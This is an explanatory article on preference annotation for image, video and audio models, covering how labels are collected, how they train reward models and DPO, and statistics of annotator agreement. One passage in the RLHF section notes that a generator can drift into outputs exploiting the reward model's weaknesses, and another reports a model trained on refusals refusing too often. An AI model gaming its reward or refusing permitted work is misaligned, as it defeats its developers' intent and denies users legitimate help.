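# Preference annotation for image, video and audio models: human comparisons, AI judgments and annotator agreement

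## What a preference label is and how models learn from it

A preference label is a recorded judgment that one output of an AI model is better than another for the same request, or that the two are tied. The labels come from people, called annotators, or from AI models, called AI judges. Developers collect hundreds of thousands of them to train models that describe, generate or edit images, video and sound. This training comes after a model has learned from a huge body of examples to produce plausible pictures or sentences, and its purpose is to make the model produce the ones people want. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, names the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 and the video generators MovieGen, HunyuanVideo and Wan among the large models whose developers added a stage of this kind.

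A preference label may record a careless click, or a sincere choice that most other people would disagree with. Models train on both kinds unless someone filters them out. The central question in preference annotation is therefore what makes a label good enough to train on.

### One label from start to finish

The web app Pick-a-Pic dates from 2023, which is old for this field, but its data are still in use and every step from click to trained model is public. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) describe how it works in *Pick-a-Pic*. A user types a prompt, and the app returns two images. The user picks the better one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one and the user chooses again, until they change the prompt. One prompt can therefore yield a long series of labels, with the same winning image in several of them.

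Each choice becomes a row in a table. Kirstain's *Dataset Card for Pick-a-Pic (v1)* lists columns for the prompt, the two images, the model that made each image, a number for the user, the time, and the labels label_0 and label_1. The labels are 1 and 0 if the user chose the first image, 0 and 1 if the user chose the second, and 0.5 each for a tie. There is no column for the reason, so the labels could be the same whether a user liked the light in the winning image or noticed six fingers in the losing one.

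Kirstain and colleagues used 583,747 such rows to train PickScore, a reward model, which learns from preference labels to score any output. They started from CLIP, an existing model that measures how well an image fits a text. For each row, the model scores both images, and a formula (in most work of this kind, the Bradley–Terry model) converts the difference between the scores into the probability that a person would choose the first image. Training adjusts the model to move that probability towards the user's choice, or towards even odds after a tie. They gave less weight to rows from frequently repeated prompts so that a few prompts would not dominate. Training took less than an hour on eight graphics processors.

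The team set aside 500 labels for testing, each with a prompt from a different user. PickScore reached 70.5% accuracy on them, with half credit when either the label or the prediction, but not both, was a tie. Random guessing got 56.8%, and human experts (friends and colleagues of the researchers) got 68.0%. Kirstain and colleagues call the result superhuman, but caution that the experts did not know what the user wanted when writing the prompt. Each label in this dataset reflects what one user wanted, which an outsider can only partly infer from the two images.

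When the researchers generated several image variants for a prompt and kept the one with the highest PickScore, human raters preferred it to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time.

Other projects collect labels differently, and even small differences change what a model can learn from them. For Hugging Face's *Open Preference Dataset for Text-to-Image Generation by the 🤗 Community* (2024), more than 250 volunteers compared images from two generators. They could answer that the first image was better, the second was better, both were good or both were bad. The last two options distinguish a tie between good images from a tie between bad ones, which Pick-a-Pic records identically.

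### Understanding tasks and generation tasks

Annotators look for different things depending on what the model produces. In an understanding task, the model receives an image, video or sound with a question and answers in text. In a generation task, the model produces an image, video or sound, or edits an existing one. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, built a test set that covers both kinds of task, from questions about ten-second audio clips to edited photographs and 3D objects.

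Factual errors matter most in understanding tasks. One record in the *IC VCO Dataset*, a collection of preference pairs for image description, contains a photograph of a landmark, a request for a comprehensive description, and two answers, one chosen and one rejected. Both answers begin with the same sentences about a grand palace in a well-kept garden. Style does not help in choosing between such answers, so someone has to check the walls, the roof and the balcony against the photograph. The usual error is hallucination, in which the text describes things that are not in the image. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, describes a method that adds factual accuracy to the reward for this reason.

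A generated picture has no original to check against. Annotators for Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, weighed beauty, fit to the prompt and overall coherence, with no fixed standard for combining them. These criteria can conflict. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often scored the prettier image higher, sometimes even when it followed the prompt less closely. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, tried to settle such conflicts in advance by having annotators judge image pairs in a strict order: fit to the prompt first, then distorted structure, then texture, then aesthetic appeal. But they point out that good generators now usually pass the first two tests, so most comparisons are decided by texture and beauty, and these are the criteria that depend most on taste.

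An image edit must also leave part of the picture unchanged. Xu and colleagues score whether an edit follows the instruction, and use a separate scorer to check that a face still belongs to the same person.

Preference data is not equally available for all media. Jin and colleagues assembled 317,000 preference pairs to train their own reward models, and the sources they list cover text, images and video but not audio.

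### Why a judgment is needed at all

A program can check some outputs. Wu's survey lists compilers and unit tests for code, rules that compare a final answer with the known one, and lookups in a knowledge base. A few properties of images are nearly as clear-cut. If a prompt asks for a shop sign with certain words, the words are either spelled correctly or not. *Z-Image* (2025), a report on an image generator, uses this example to explain how its developers sort images into chosen and rejected.

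Most of what people want from a picture or a piece of music cannot be checked this way. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model, argues that an open-ended writing request seldom has a single best answer, so training a model to imitate one reference text teaches it the wrong lesson. The model's developers found that preference learning helped most on tasks where people can tell better from worse but cannot fully list the criteria.

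The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), one of the best-known automatic measures of image quality, has been a poor substitute for human judgment. It compares the statistics of a batch of generated images with those of a batch of real photographs, and ignores the prompts. Kirstain and colleagues had people compare the output of nine generators on ordinary photo captions. The ranking by FID correlated with the human ranking at −0.900, while the ranking by PickScore, which was trained on preference labels, correlated at 0.917. Nine generators is a small sample, and they date from 2023, but a measure that nearly reverses the human ranking is a poor training target.

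Training by imitation also requires someone to produce the ideal answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one. The gap is wider for pictures and music, because few annotators could paint the portrait or record the song that a prompt describes, but nearly all can say which of two attempts they prefer.

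### Three uses of the same label

The older way of training on labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model on the labels, then train the generator to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Xu and colleagues train the image model Qwen-Image-2.0 with a type of procedure in which the generator makes a group of images for one prompt and reward models score each image. Training then shifts the generator towards the images that score above the group's average and away from the rest. Their final reward models learned from ratings of single images on a scale of 1 to 5, not from pairs. The score only estimates what people like, and Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained to raise it can drift into outputs that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The standard precaution is a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

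After this training, Qwen-Image-2.0 gained 78 Elo points in a text-to-image arena and 93 in an image-editing arena. Arenas calculate Elo ratings from votes between pairs of outputs. On the usual scale, a 78-point lead means the trained version would win about 61% of direct comparisons with the untrained one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs with a known winner and loser, without a separate reward model to score outputs. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model for reference. With a text model, training makes the winning answer more probable relative to the losing one than it was in the frozen copy. The probability of a finished image is hard to compute for current image generators, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, so developers use a substitute. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes one version, which mixes noise into both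 images and measures how accurately the model predicts the path between noise and picture. Training then reduces the model's error on the winner relative to its error on the loser, again compared with the frozen copy.

Developers can build DPO pairs from judgments that were not collected as pairs. For the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), annotators picked the best and worst of several images for the same prompt. For the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), annotators rated six images per prompt from 1 to 5. The developers then discarded the images rated 3 and paired those rated 4 or 5 with those rated 1 or 2. DPO does not require a reward model, but the developers of Index SLM used one to score their model's own answers and built DPO pairs for writing tasks from the scores.

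Each method has drawbacks. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a paper on filling in missing parts of images, describes DPO training as more efficient. A reward model takes more work, but Wu notes that developers can reuse it on other tasks and on new outputs as the generator improves, whereas a fixed set of DPO pairs becomes outdated.

The third use of labels is to test reward models and AI judges, which changes no generator. Developers hold some labels back, show the pairs to a reward model or an AI judge, and count how often its choice matches the label. The 500 test labels of Pick-a-Pic served this purpose, and the human-labelled test set of Jin and colleagues, with 3,725 pairs, exists only for this purpose. Each record in that set includes a written criterion, so the same two outputs can have different winners depending on what the user cares about. The results depend heavily on how the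 test handles ties. One of Jin and colleagues' own reward models matched the human label on 73.68% of pairs when they left ties out, and on 65.36% when a tie was a possible answer. An error in a test label also does a different kind of harm from an error in a training label, because it lowers a reward model's score when the model chose correctly.

### People and AI judges as sources

The method developed alongside text models. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) credits the two-stage procedure of training a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning to Christiano and colleagues in 2017, Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 and Ouyang and colleagues in 2022. The 2022 work produced InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023.

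All of these relied on human choices, which are slow and expensive to collect. AI feedback, the use of AI judges' preference labels for training, goes back to 2022, when Bai and colleagues used a mix of human and AI labels in their work on chat assistants. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared the two sources directly by training one summarizing model on human labels and another on labels from a language model. Both started from a model that had learned from example summaries but not from preference labels. Human evaluators preferred the version trained on human labels to that starting model 73% of the time and the version trained on AI labels 71% of the time, a difference small enough to be noise. The researchers estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much.

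That work was on text, where the judge reads exactly what a person would read. An AI judge of a photograph or a recording can also fail by seeing or hearing it incorrectly. Some developers therefore split the work between models and people. For Z-Image, a vision-language model (one that takes in images and text and answers in text) made the pairs for objective matters such as spelling, and people checked them afterwards.

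Developers discard many preference labels, whoever supplies them. Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 annotators judge each pair and trained only on pairs where confidence in the shared answer exceeded 95%. Jin and colleagues dropped 15% of the records that reached the final check because the annotators' preferences conflicted. Such filters remove careless labels, but they also remove close calls, so the reward model has to extrapolate on the pairs that people find hard to judge.

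Preference labels also become outdated as generators improve. The second version of Pick-a-Pic holds 851,293 pairs of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and other generators of that period. *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on training fast image generators, still lists it among its datasets. Ma and colleagues argue that scores trained on images with such a narrow range of quality are unreliable for judging newer models.

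Training on preference labels can harm a model even when the labels are clearly correct. To make Index SLM safer, its developers tried DPO pairs that preferred a human-written refusal to the model's own unsafe answer. The refusals were the better answers, but their wording was something the model would hardly ever produce, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose existing abilities. The developers saw neither problem when they used refusals the model had generated itself.

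## How annotator agreement is measured

To find out whether a preference label was a careless click or a widely shared judgment, researchers usually give the same item to several annotators and compare their answers. At least half a dozen statistics are commonly used to measure agreement, many of them from psychology and medicine, and they can give very different figures for the same labels. To interpret a published figure, readers need to know which statistic it is and whether it describes one person's labels or an average over several people.

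### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators gave the same answer. Suppose two people each choose one image from each of the same 100 pairs. If they choose the same image in 80 pairs, raw agreement is 80%. With more annotators, researchers usually average the figure over every pair of annotators.

Raw agreement is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two annotators guessing at random would agree about half the time on a two-way choice and about a fifth of the time on a five-point question, so 80% agreement is a better result on the five-point question. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics for language data, James (2026) calls raw agreement a useful baseline but warns that it can overstate reliability.

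Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (raw agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is calculated from how often each annotator picks each option. If two annotators each pick A half the time, they would both pick A by chance in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both pick B in another 25%, so their expected agreement is 50%. If their raw agreement is 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means they achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

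### The effect of answer frequencies

Kappa depends on how often the annotators give each answer as well as on how often they agree. If raw agreement stays at 80% but each annotator now picks A in 90 of the 100 pairs, they must both pick A in 80 pairs and disagree on the other 20. Expected agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11.

The negative value reflects a real disagreement about B. Each annotator picked B ten times, and the other never agreed, so these labels don't show in which pairs B was better. The value still looks absurd for two people who agree four times out of five, and James notes that statisticians speak of a "kappa paradox".

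Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which the skew affects much less. For a two-way choice, it sets expected agreement at twice the share of A answers times the share of B answers, here 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. AC1 is then (0.80 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.76. With the same 80% raw agreement but evenly split answers, AC1 and kappa are both 0.60. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a paper on judging text, gives both statistics for a yes-or-no question that annotators answered with yes only 11.8% of the time. Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, which together imply raw agreement of about 88%. AC1 stays close to raw agreement when one answer is rare, so a high value does not show that annotators can recognise the rare case. If the rare case is a defect that developers want to find, kappa is more informative, provided it is reported with raw agreement and the answer frequencies.

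In pairwise comparisons, the answer frequencies also depend on what the letters A and B stand for. Suppose A is always the image from a new generator, B is always the image from an old one, and each annotator prefers the new generator in 90% of pairs. As in the example above, kappa is −0.11. If the letters are shuffled so that the new generator's image is A in only half the pairs, the annotators still choose the same images and agree on 80% of pairs. But each now picks A about half the time, so kappa rises to about 0.60. The lower kappa measures whether annotators agree on the exceptions to the new generator's general lead, while the higher one also counts their agreement on the lead itself.

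When two annotators choose between two options and have the same answer frequencies, expected agreement is lowest, at 50%, if the options are chosen equally often. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), Li, Groos and Bent asked 115 people to look at two pairs of words or images and choose the pair whose members were more alike. On the 161 comparisons with exactly two answers, raw agreement was 52.8% and kappa was 0.056. The researchers partly blame the low kappa on the nearly even split between the two options, which they think made expected agreement high. But an even split makes expected agreement low, and kappa was low because people agreed hardly more often than expected by chance.

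Skewed answers also limit how high kappa can go when researchers compare a scoring model with people. For *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) made image pairs in which one image fits the prompt and the other shows a more typical object but gets a detail wrong. On their pairs of objects, a scorer trained for this task chose the correct image 98% of the time, but its kappa with the majority of human annotators was 0.178. GPT-5, used as a judge, chose correctly 54% of the time and had a kappa of 0.265. The human majority picked the correct image in 82% of pairs. If all the remaining pairs count as human votes for the wrong image, the scorer could not have got a kappa much above 0.2. GPT-5 could have reached about 0.4 because it split its choices more evenly, so the scorer's lower kappa is not evidence that it judged worse than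 GPT-5.

### More annotators and missing labels

Cohen's kappa requires the same two people to label every item. In *Measurement Without Validity*, a critique of how researchers evaluate AI agents, Caban (2026) points out that few projects meet this condition, because their annotators come from a changing crowd. Li and colleagues did not meet it either, since any two of their 115 participants could have answered a given comparison.

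Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, works for any number of annotators, and different people can label different items, as long as each item has the same number of labels. Suppose three annotators label each of five image pairs, and the answers are AAA, AAA, AAB, ABB and BBB. Agreement on an image pair is the share of the three possible pairings of annotators that gave the same answer. It is 1 when all three people agree and one third when they split two to one, so the average over the five image pairs is 0.733. Of the 15 labels, nine are A and six are B, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Fleiss' kappa is therefore (0.733 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.44.

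Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In the same example, observed disagreement is 1 − 0.733 = 0.267. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the 15 differ, which is 2 × 9 × 6 / (15 × 14) = 0.514. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.267 / 0.514 = 0.48. Alpha differs slightly from Fleiss' kappa because its chance estimate excludes pairs that match a label with itself. This difference disappears as the number of labels grows.

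Alpha's main advantage is that it can handle missing labels. If one annotator skips the last image pair, that pair has only two labels and Fleiss' formula no longer applies. Alpha still works because it weights each item by its number of labels. Of the 14 remaining labels, nine are A and five are B, so observed disagreement becomes 0.286, expected disagreement 0.495 and alpha 0.42. The calculation excludes any item with a single label, since there is no other label to compare it with.

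When two annotators label every item, alpha is approximately equal to Cohen's kappa only if they choose each answer at similar rates, although James describes the two measures as mathematically equivalent in this case. Suppose two annotators agree on 60 of 100 pairs, and one picks A 60 times while the other picks it 30 times. Cohen's kappa is 0.26 and alpha is 0.20. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own rates, so it is higher than alpha when those rates differ. Alpha pools the answers and counts the difference in rates as disagreement. Alpha is usually the better choice for preference labels because the model is trained without information about who supplied each label.

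Any agreement statistic will be misleading if the labels record the position of the preferred output instead of which output it was. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people compare two answers to the same request, either as text or as speech, and varied which answer came first. When they coded the choices as first, second or tie, alpha was 0.010 for speech and 0.031 for text. Two people who preferred the same answer but were given it in different positions had opposite codes, so their agreement counted as disagreement.

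### Ratings and rankings

Ratings need a statistic that can tell a near miss from a wide one. In this example, three annotators rate four images from 1 to 5:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Image 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Image 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The annotators broadly agree about which images are good, but raw agreement on the exact rating is only 25%. Alpha can use different distances between answers, and the choice matters a great deal here:

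- With the nominal distance, every difference counts the same, and alpha is 0.12.
- With the interval distance, a difference counts by its square, so a gap of two points weighs four times as much as a gap of one. Alpha is 0.69.
- With the ordinal distance, a difference depends on how many of the ratings lie between the two values. This avoids the assumption that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Alpha is 0.72.

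The nominal distance suits unordered labels, such as the names of objects, but it discards most of the information in ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. When there are only two raters, weighted kappa can be used to count close ratings as partial agreement.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats the ratings as numbers and asks how much of their variation comes from the items. A standard analysis of variance splits the variation in the table into 1.44 from differences between images, 0.28 from differences between annotators (the second is stricter than the others) and 0.22 that neither explains. ICC(2,1) is the share that comes from the images:

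ICC(2,1) = 1.44 / (1.44 + 0.28 + 0.22) = 0.74

The 2 in ICC(2,1) means that the annotators are treated as a random sample from a larger pool, so differences in their strictness count as error. The 1 means that the figure applies to a single annotator's ratings. ICC(2,k) applies to the average of k annotators' ratings. Averaging doesn't change the variance between images, but it divides the other two parts of the variance by k. With three annotators, ICC(2,3) is 1.44 / (1.44 + 0.50 / 3) = 0.90.

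James explains that another version, ICC(3,1), treats these particular annotators as the only ones of interest and ignores constant differences in strictness, which would raise the single-annotator figure here to 0.87. If a paper reports "the ICC" without the two numbers in brackets, readers can't tell which version it used.

If annotators put several outputs in order from worst to best, the usual statistic is Kendall's W. Add up the ranks that each output received, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. For m annotators and n outputs without ties:

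W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

When the ratings in the table are converted to ranks, the first two annotators order the images identically and the third swaps the last two. The rank totals are 3, 6, 10 and 11, their average is 7.5, and S is 41. W is 12 × 41 / (9 × 60) = 0.91. The second annotator's strictness does not affect W because it does not change the order. W ranges from 0 to 1, but random rankings give an average of 1/m, which is 0.33 for three annotators, so a W of 0.4 from three people is hardly better than chance.

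The recommendations of Caban and James for common kinds of preference data come down to this, with Kendall's W added for rankings:

| Labels | Who labels | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, pass or fail | The same two people throughout | Cohen's kappa |
| A or B, pass or fail | Changing people, same number per item | Fleiss' kappa |
| Any scale, with gaps | Any number of people | Krippendorff's alpha with a suitable distance |
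| Ratings from 1 to 5 | Two people | Weighted kappa or ordinal alpha |
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | Three or more people | Ordinal alpha |
| Scores on a continuous slider | Two or more people | ICC or interval alpha |
| Full rankings | Two or more people | Kendall's W |

Researchers often don't report chance-corrected agreement. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected figure. The sample was hand-picked and came from a neighbouring field, so the share could differ among papers on preference data.

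### One label or an average

A single person's ratings can be unreliable while the average of several people's ratings is quite dependable, because individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, predicts how much averaging helps. If r is the reliability of one annotator, the reliability of the average of k annotators is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

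With r = 0.25 and nine annotators, this is 2.25 / 3 = 0.75. The gains shrink as annotators are added:

| Annotators per item | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.75 |
| 27 | 0.90 |

The formula links ICC(2,1) to ICC(2,k). For text, Broukhim and colleagues found an ICC(2,1) of 0.241 and, with about nine people per answer, an ICC(2,k) of 0.738, as the formula predicts. Both figures describe the same ratings, so someone who read only one of them would think the annotators either nearly useless or fairly consistent, depending on which it was.

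The relevant figure depends on how the developer uses the labels. Pick-a-Pic trained on individual clicks, so the reliability of one label describes its data. Ma and colleagues trained on a group's shared answer, so the reliability of the combined judgment is more relevant to their work.

Majority labels, like averages, become more reliable as annotators are added. Suppose that on every image pair 70% of people would choose one image and 30% the other. Two people picked at random then agree 58% of the time, and if A and B are chosen equally often overall, kappa is only 0.16. The majority of three annotators matches the more popular choice 78% of the time, and the majority of nine matches it 90% of the time. This calculation and the Spearman–Brown formula both assume that annotators make their errors independently, so adding annotators does not remove an error they all share.

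### Three ways to treat ties

Many preference questions allow a tie, and researchers handle ties in at least three ways. Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs of images, labeled A and B. They choose the same image in 60 pairs, choose different images in 10 and both declare a tie in 10. In the remaining 20, one declares a tie and the other chooses an image. Each annotator chooses A 40 times, chooses B 40 times and declares a tie 20 times.

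| Treatment of ties | Pairs counted | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 70 | 86% | 0.71 |
| Counted as half | 100 | 80% | 0.58 |
| Kept as a third answer | 100 | 70% | 0.53 |

Dropping ties excludes every comparison that at least one annotator called a tie, which raises agreement because these comparisons tend to be close. Counting ties as half gives half a point when one annotator declares a tie and the other makes a choice, and a full point when both declare a tie. Keeping ties as a third answer treats "A" against "tie" as a complete disagreement, just like "A" against "B".

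Raw agreement varies by 16 percentage points across the rows, even though the people and their judgments are the same in each. Some papers do not state which rule they used, which makes their figures hard to compare.

Roy and colleagues treated a tie as the midpoint between the two images and used weighted kappa with squared distances, so a tie against a choice counts as a quarter of the disagreement between two opposite choices. In the example, this gives a kappa of 0.625. Their six annotators averaged 0.681 on this measure, which would probably have been lower if every tie against a choice had counted as a full disagreement. Li and colleagues gave the model under test half a point when the people who answered a comparison were evenly split, whichever side the model took.

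The half-credit rule makes sense when a tie lies between the two choices. It works less well if annotators also choose a tie when both outputs are terrible or when they cannot decide. In that case, a third answer or two separate kinds of tie would describe the data more accurately.

### Where words like "moderate" come from

Papers often describe kappa values with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", which come from Landis and Koch (1977), *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data*. The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/kappa/magnitude* lists 0.01 to 0.20 as slight, 0.21 to 0.40 as fair, 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial and anything higher as almost perfect. Landis and Koch based these boundaries on their own opinion and offered no evidence for them. Fleiss later proposed different boundaries, with 0.40 to 0.75 counting as fair to good.

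Fixed grades do not work well because kappa depends on the number of possible answers and how often each occurs, as well as on the annotators' skill. If two annotators each give the correct answer 85% of the time and otherwise pick a wrong answer at random, their kappa is 0.49 (moderate) with two equally common answers and 0.66 (substantial) with five. Skewed answer frequencies can distort kappa more, as in the example where 80% raw agreement produced a kappa below zero.

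The label used to describe agreement also depends on the statistic. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, one group of annotators agreed on 72.1% of their choices between texts, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.421, which is moderate on the scale of Landis and Koch. Krippendorff's alpha for the same group's individual grades was 0.571, which is not reliable by Krippendorff's standard. He advised relying on data only from 0.80 upwards and drawing tentative conclusions from about 0.67. The ICC for the average grade of several annotators was 0.802, which is good by a common guideline for ICCs.

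Caban calls it a category error to use the Landis–Koch scale to decide whether an AI judge is good enough. He proposes minimum values of alpha that rise with the stakes: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for deciding whether to release a system. Setting a higher minimum where mistakes are more serious makes more sense than using one scale for everything, but these cut-offs are also conventions. A fixed minimum is also a problem for preference labels because two attentive people with different tastes can disagree about most pictures, and their alpha could be as low as that of two people who clicked at random.

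## Pairwise choices, rankings, ratings and pass/fail questions

How often annotators agree depends on the form of the question as well as on their tastes. Most preference data comes from four kinds of question. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator chooses the better of two outputs, and in a ranking, the annotator puts several outputs in order. For a rating, the annotator gives a single output a score, such as 1 to 5. For a pass/fail question, the annotator decides whether a single output meets one stated criterion.

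### How many answers each form needs

Comparing every pair of n images made from the same prompt takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments, while rating each image once takes only n. Four images make 6 pairs, nine make 36 and fifty make 1,225. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), which tests whether video generators can solve visual puzzles, used nine models and 500 prompts, making 4,500 videos to rate or 18,000 pairs to compare.

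Ranking takes less work per pair because one ordered list settles every pair in it. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C doesn't need to compare A and C. Six images have 720 possible orders, and no single choice between two images is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain, so sorting six images can take 10 choices even with the best method. Comparing every pair would take 15. For fifty images, sorting can take about 215 choices, while comparing every pair would take 1,225.

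A ranking is harder to produce. The annotator has to keep all six images in mind, and with video or sound they have to replay clips they have half forgotten. If the form does not allow ties, they must also invent an order for images they like equally. A single mistake can also affect more of the data. An annotator who overlooks a misspelled shop sign in one image may rank it too high, which can produce wrong labels for all five pairs that include it. With separate comparisons, they would have had five chances to notice the sign.

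Annotators for Qwen-Image picked only the best and worst image from each set. With n images, these two picks settle 2n − 3 pairs, because the best image beats all the others and the worst loses to all the others. For six images, that is 9 of the 15 pairs, but the order of the middle four remains unknown.

| Form | Answers for six images | What it records | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
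| Pairwise comparison | 15 for all pairs | Which of two images is better | Both may be bad, and close pairs are hard to call |
| Full ranking | 1 ordered list | The order of all six | Memory, forced order between equals |
| Best and worst | 2 picks | 9 of the 15 pairs | The middle four stay unordered |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 6 | The level of each image | People use the scale differently |
| Pass/fail | 6 per criterion | Whether each image meets the criterion | All images that pass look equally good |

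### Pairs and ratings from the same experts

To test whether ratings or pairwise choices give more consistent labels, researchers need the same people to judge the same outputs both ways. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, did this with 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting and 150 paintings. Five experts judged 50 flower-and-bird paintings, another five judged 50 landscapes, and the other five judged 50 figure paintings. Each expert first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality, which produced 3,750 ratings in total. After two days' rest, the same experts compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category on the same five criteria, with ties allowed, which produced 45,900 pairwise judgments in total.

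The researchers then ranked the 50 paintings for each expert, once directly from the ratings and once by Elo scores calculated from the pairwise choices. Kendall's W, averaged over the 15 combinations of category and criterion, was 0.795 for the rankings from pairs and 0.697 for the rankings from ratings. Random rankings by five people would average 0.20. W was higher for the pairs in 14 of the 15 combinations. The researchers also checked the rankings against three quality tiers that experts had set through discussion. For sets of three paintings, one from each tier, the rankings from pairs had the right order 92% of the time, compared with 86% for the rankings from ratings.

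This test gives pairwise comparison an advantage over rating. With 612 pairs and 50 paintings, each expert compares each painting about 24 times on each criterion but rates it only once. One careless rating can therefore move a painting past a dozen others, while one careless comparison out of 24 hardly changes its rank.

Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a control that gives both forms the same number of judgments. They converted each expert's ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs, counting the higher-rated painting as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. They measured agreement on single choices, so that neither form gained from averaging. Fleiss' kappa was 0.373 for the real comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings. All five experts gave the same answer on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly and on 28.7% with converted ratings. Direct comparison therefore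 has a smaller advantage than the headline figures suggest, but averaging does not explain all of it.

The five-point scale may explain part of what remains. Even an expert who spreads 50 paintings evenly over five scores gives equal scores to 225 of the 1,225 pairs, or 18%. These pairs become ties after conversion, and Fleiss' kappa treats a tie against a choice as a complete disagreement. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving out pairs with equal ratings. Its eight participants judged how well captions fit images. Dropping the closest calls should favour the ratings, but the participants still agreed more often when they compared directly. The group was small, but the result suggests that the coarse scale is not the whole explanation either.

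Another cause is that people use the same scale differently. The painting experts could look at reference paintings for each score while they rated, but their average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases, while another did so in 81%. A pairwise comparison avoids this problem because a strict expert and a lenient one can still prefer the same painting.

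The experts also always did the ratings first, so they had some practice before they compared pairs. Zhao and colleagues chose this order to keep the comparisons from influencing the ratings, and they acknowledge that familiarity with the paintings may have had some effect. No group did the tasks in the opposite order, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Some of the remaining disagreement came from experts contradicting themselves. When a pair came up a second time, individual experts repeated their earlier answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. Their choices were rarely circular, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Depending on the expert, this happened in between 0.10% and 4.47% of triples. For judges like these, it is reasonably safe to reduce the work of ranking by inferring some comparisons from others.

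### The cost of the extra consistency

The 15 experts spent a combined total of about 7 hours on the ratings and about 108 hours on the comparisons. The comparisons took longer because there were so many pairs. The typical expert needed 21 to 28 seconds to judge a pair on all five criteria and 12 to 46 seconds to rate a single painting on all five.

For the same money, a developer could collect ratings from more people. The average correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.739 when the rankings came from pairwise comparisons and 0.621 when they came from ratings. If these figures represent the reliability of one expert, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts that ratings from nine experts per category would be about as reliable as comparisons from five. The ratings would take about 13 hours, compared with 108 for the comparisons. This rough estimate assumes that the experts make independent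 errors and that the developer can find 12 more specialists. But it suggests that ratings require less annotation time for similar reliability, while pairwise comparisons are more useful when experts are scarce.

Fewer pairs might also have been enough. Before settling on 612 pairs, Zhao and colleagues had a vision-language model judge all 1,225 and checked how well smaller samples reproduced the full ranking. The correlation was 0.986 at 612 pairs and had levelled off well before that point. The model's choices may be more or less consistent than an expert's, so this result is only a guide. Ranking 50 paintings together requires at least 49 pairs, because with fewer, some paintings would have no direct or indirect link to the rest.

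### Why ratings are still needed

A preference for one painting over another doesn't show whether either is good, since both could be masterpieces or both could be dreadful. It also doesn't show how either compares with paintings outside the pair. No expert compared a landscape with a figure painting, so the pairs cannot show whether the best landscape is better than the best figure painting.

Zhao and colleagues used the ratings to tie the scores from the pairs to the five-point scale. For each category and criterion, they chose as anchors three to six paintings with average ratings near 2, 3 or 4 on which the experts had agreed closely. They calculated the scores in two ways, and the results differed by an average of 0.157 points with anchors and 0.282 without. The anchors affected the level of the scores but hardly changed the ranking of the paintings, with correlations of about 0.99 or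 higher between versions.

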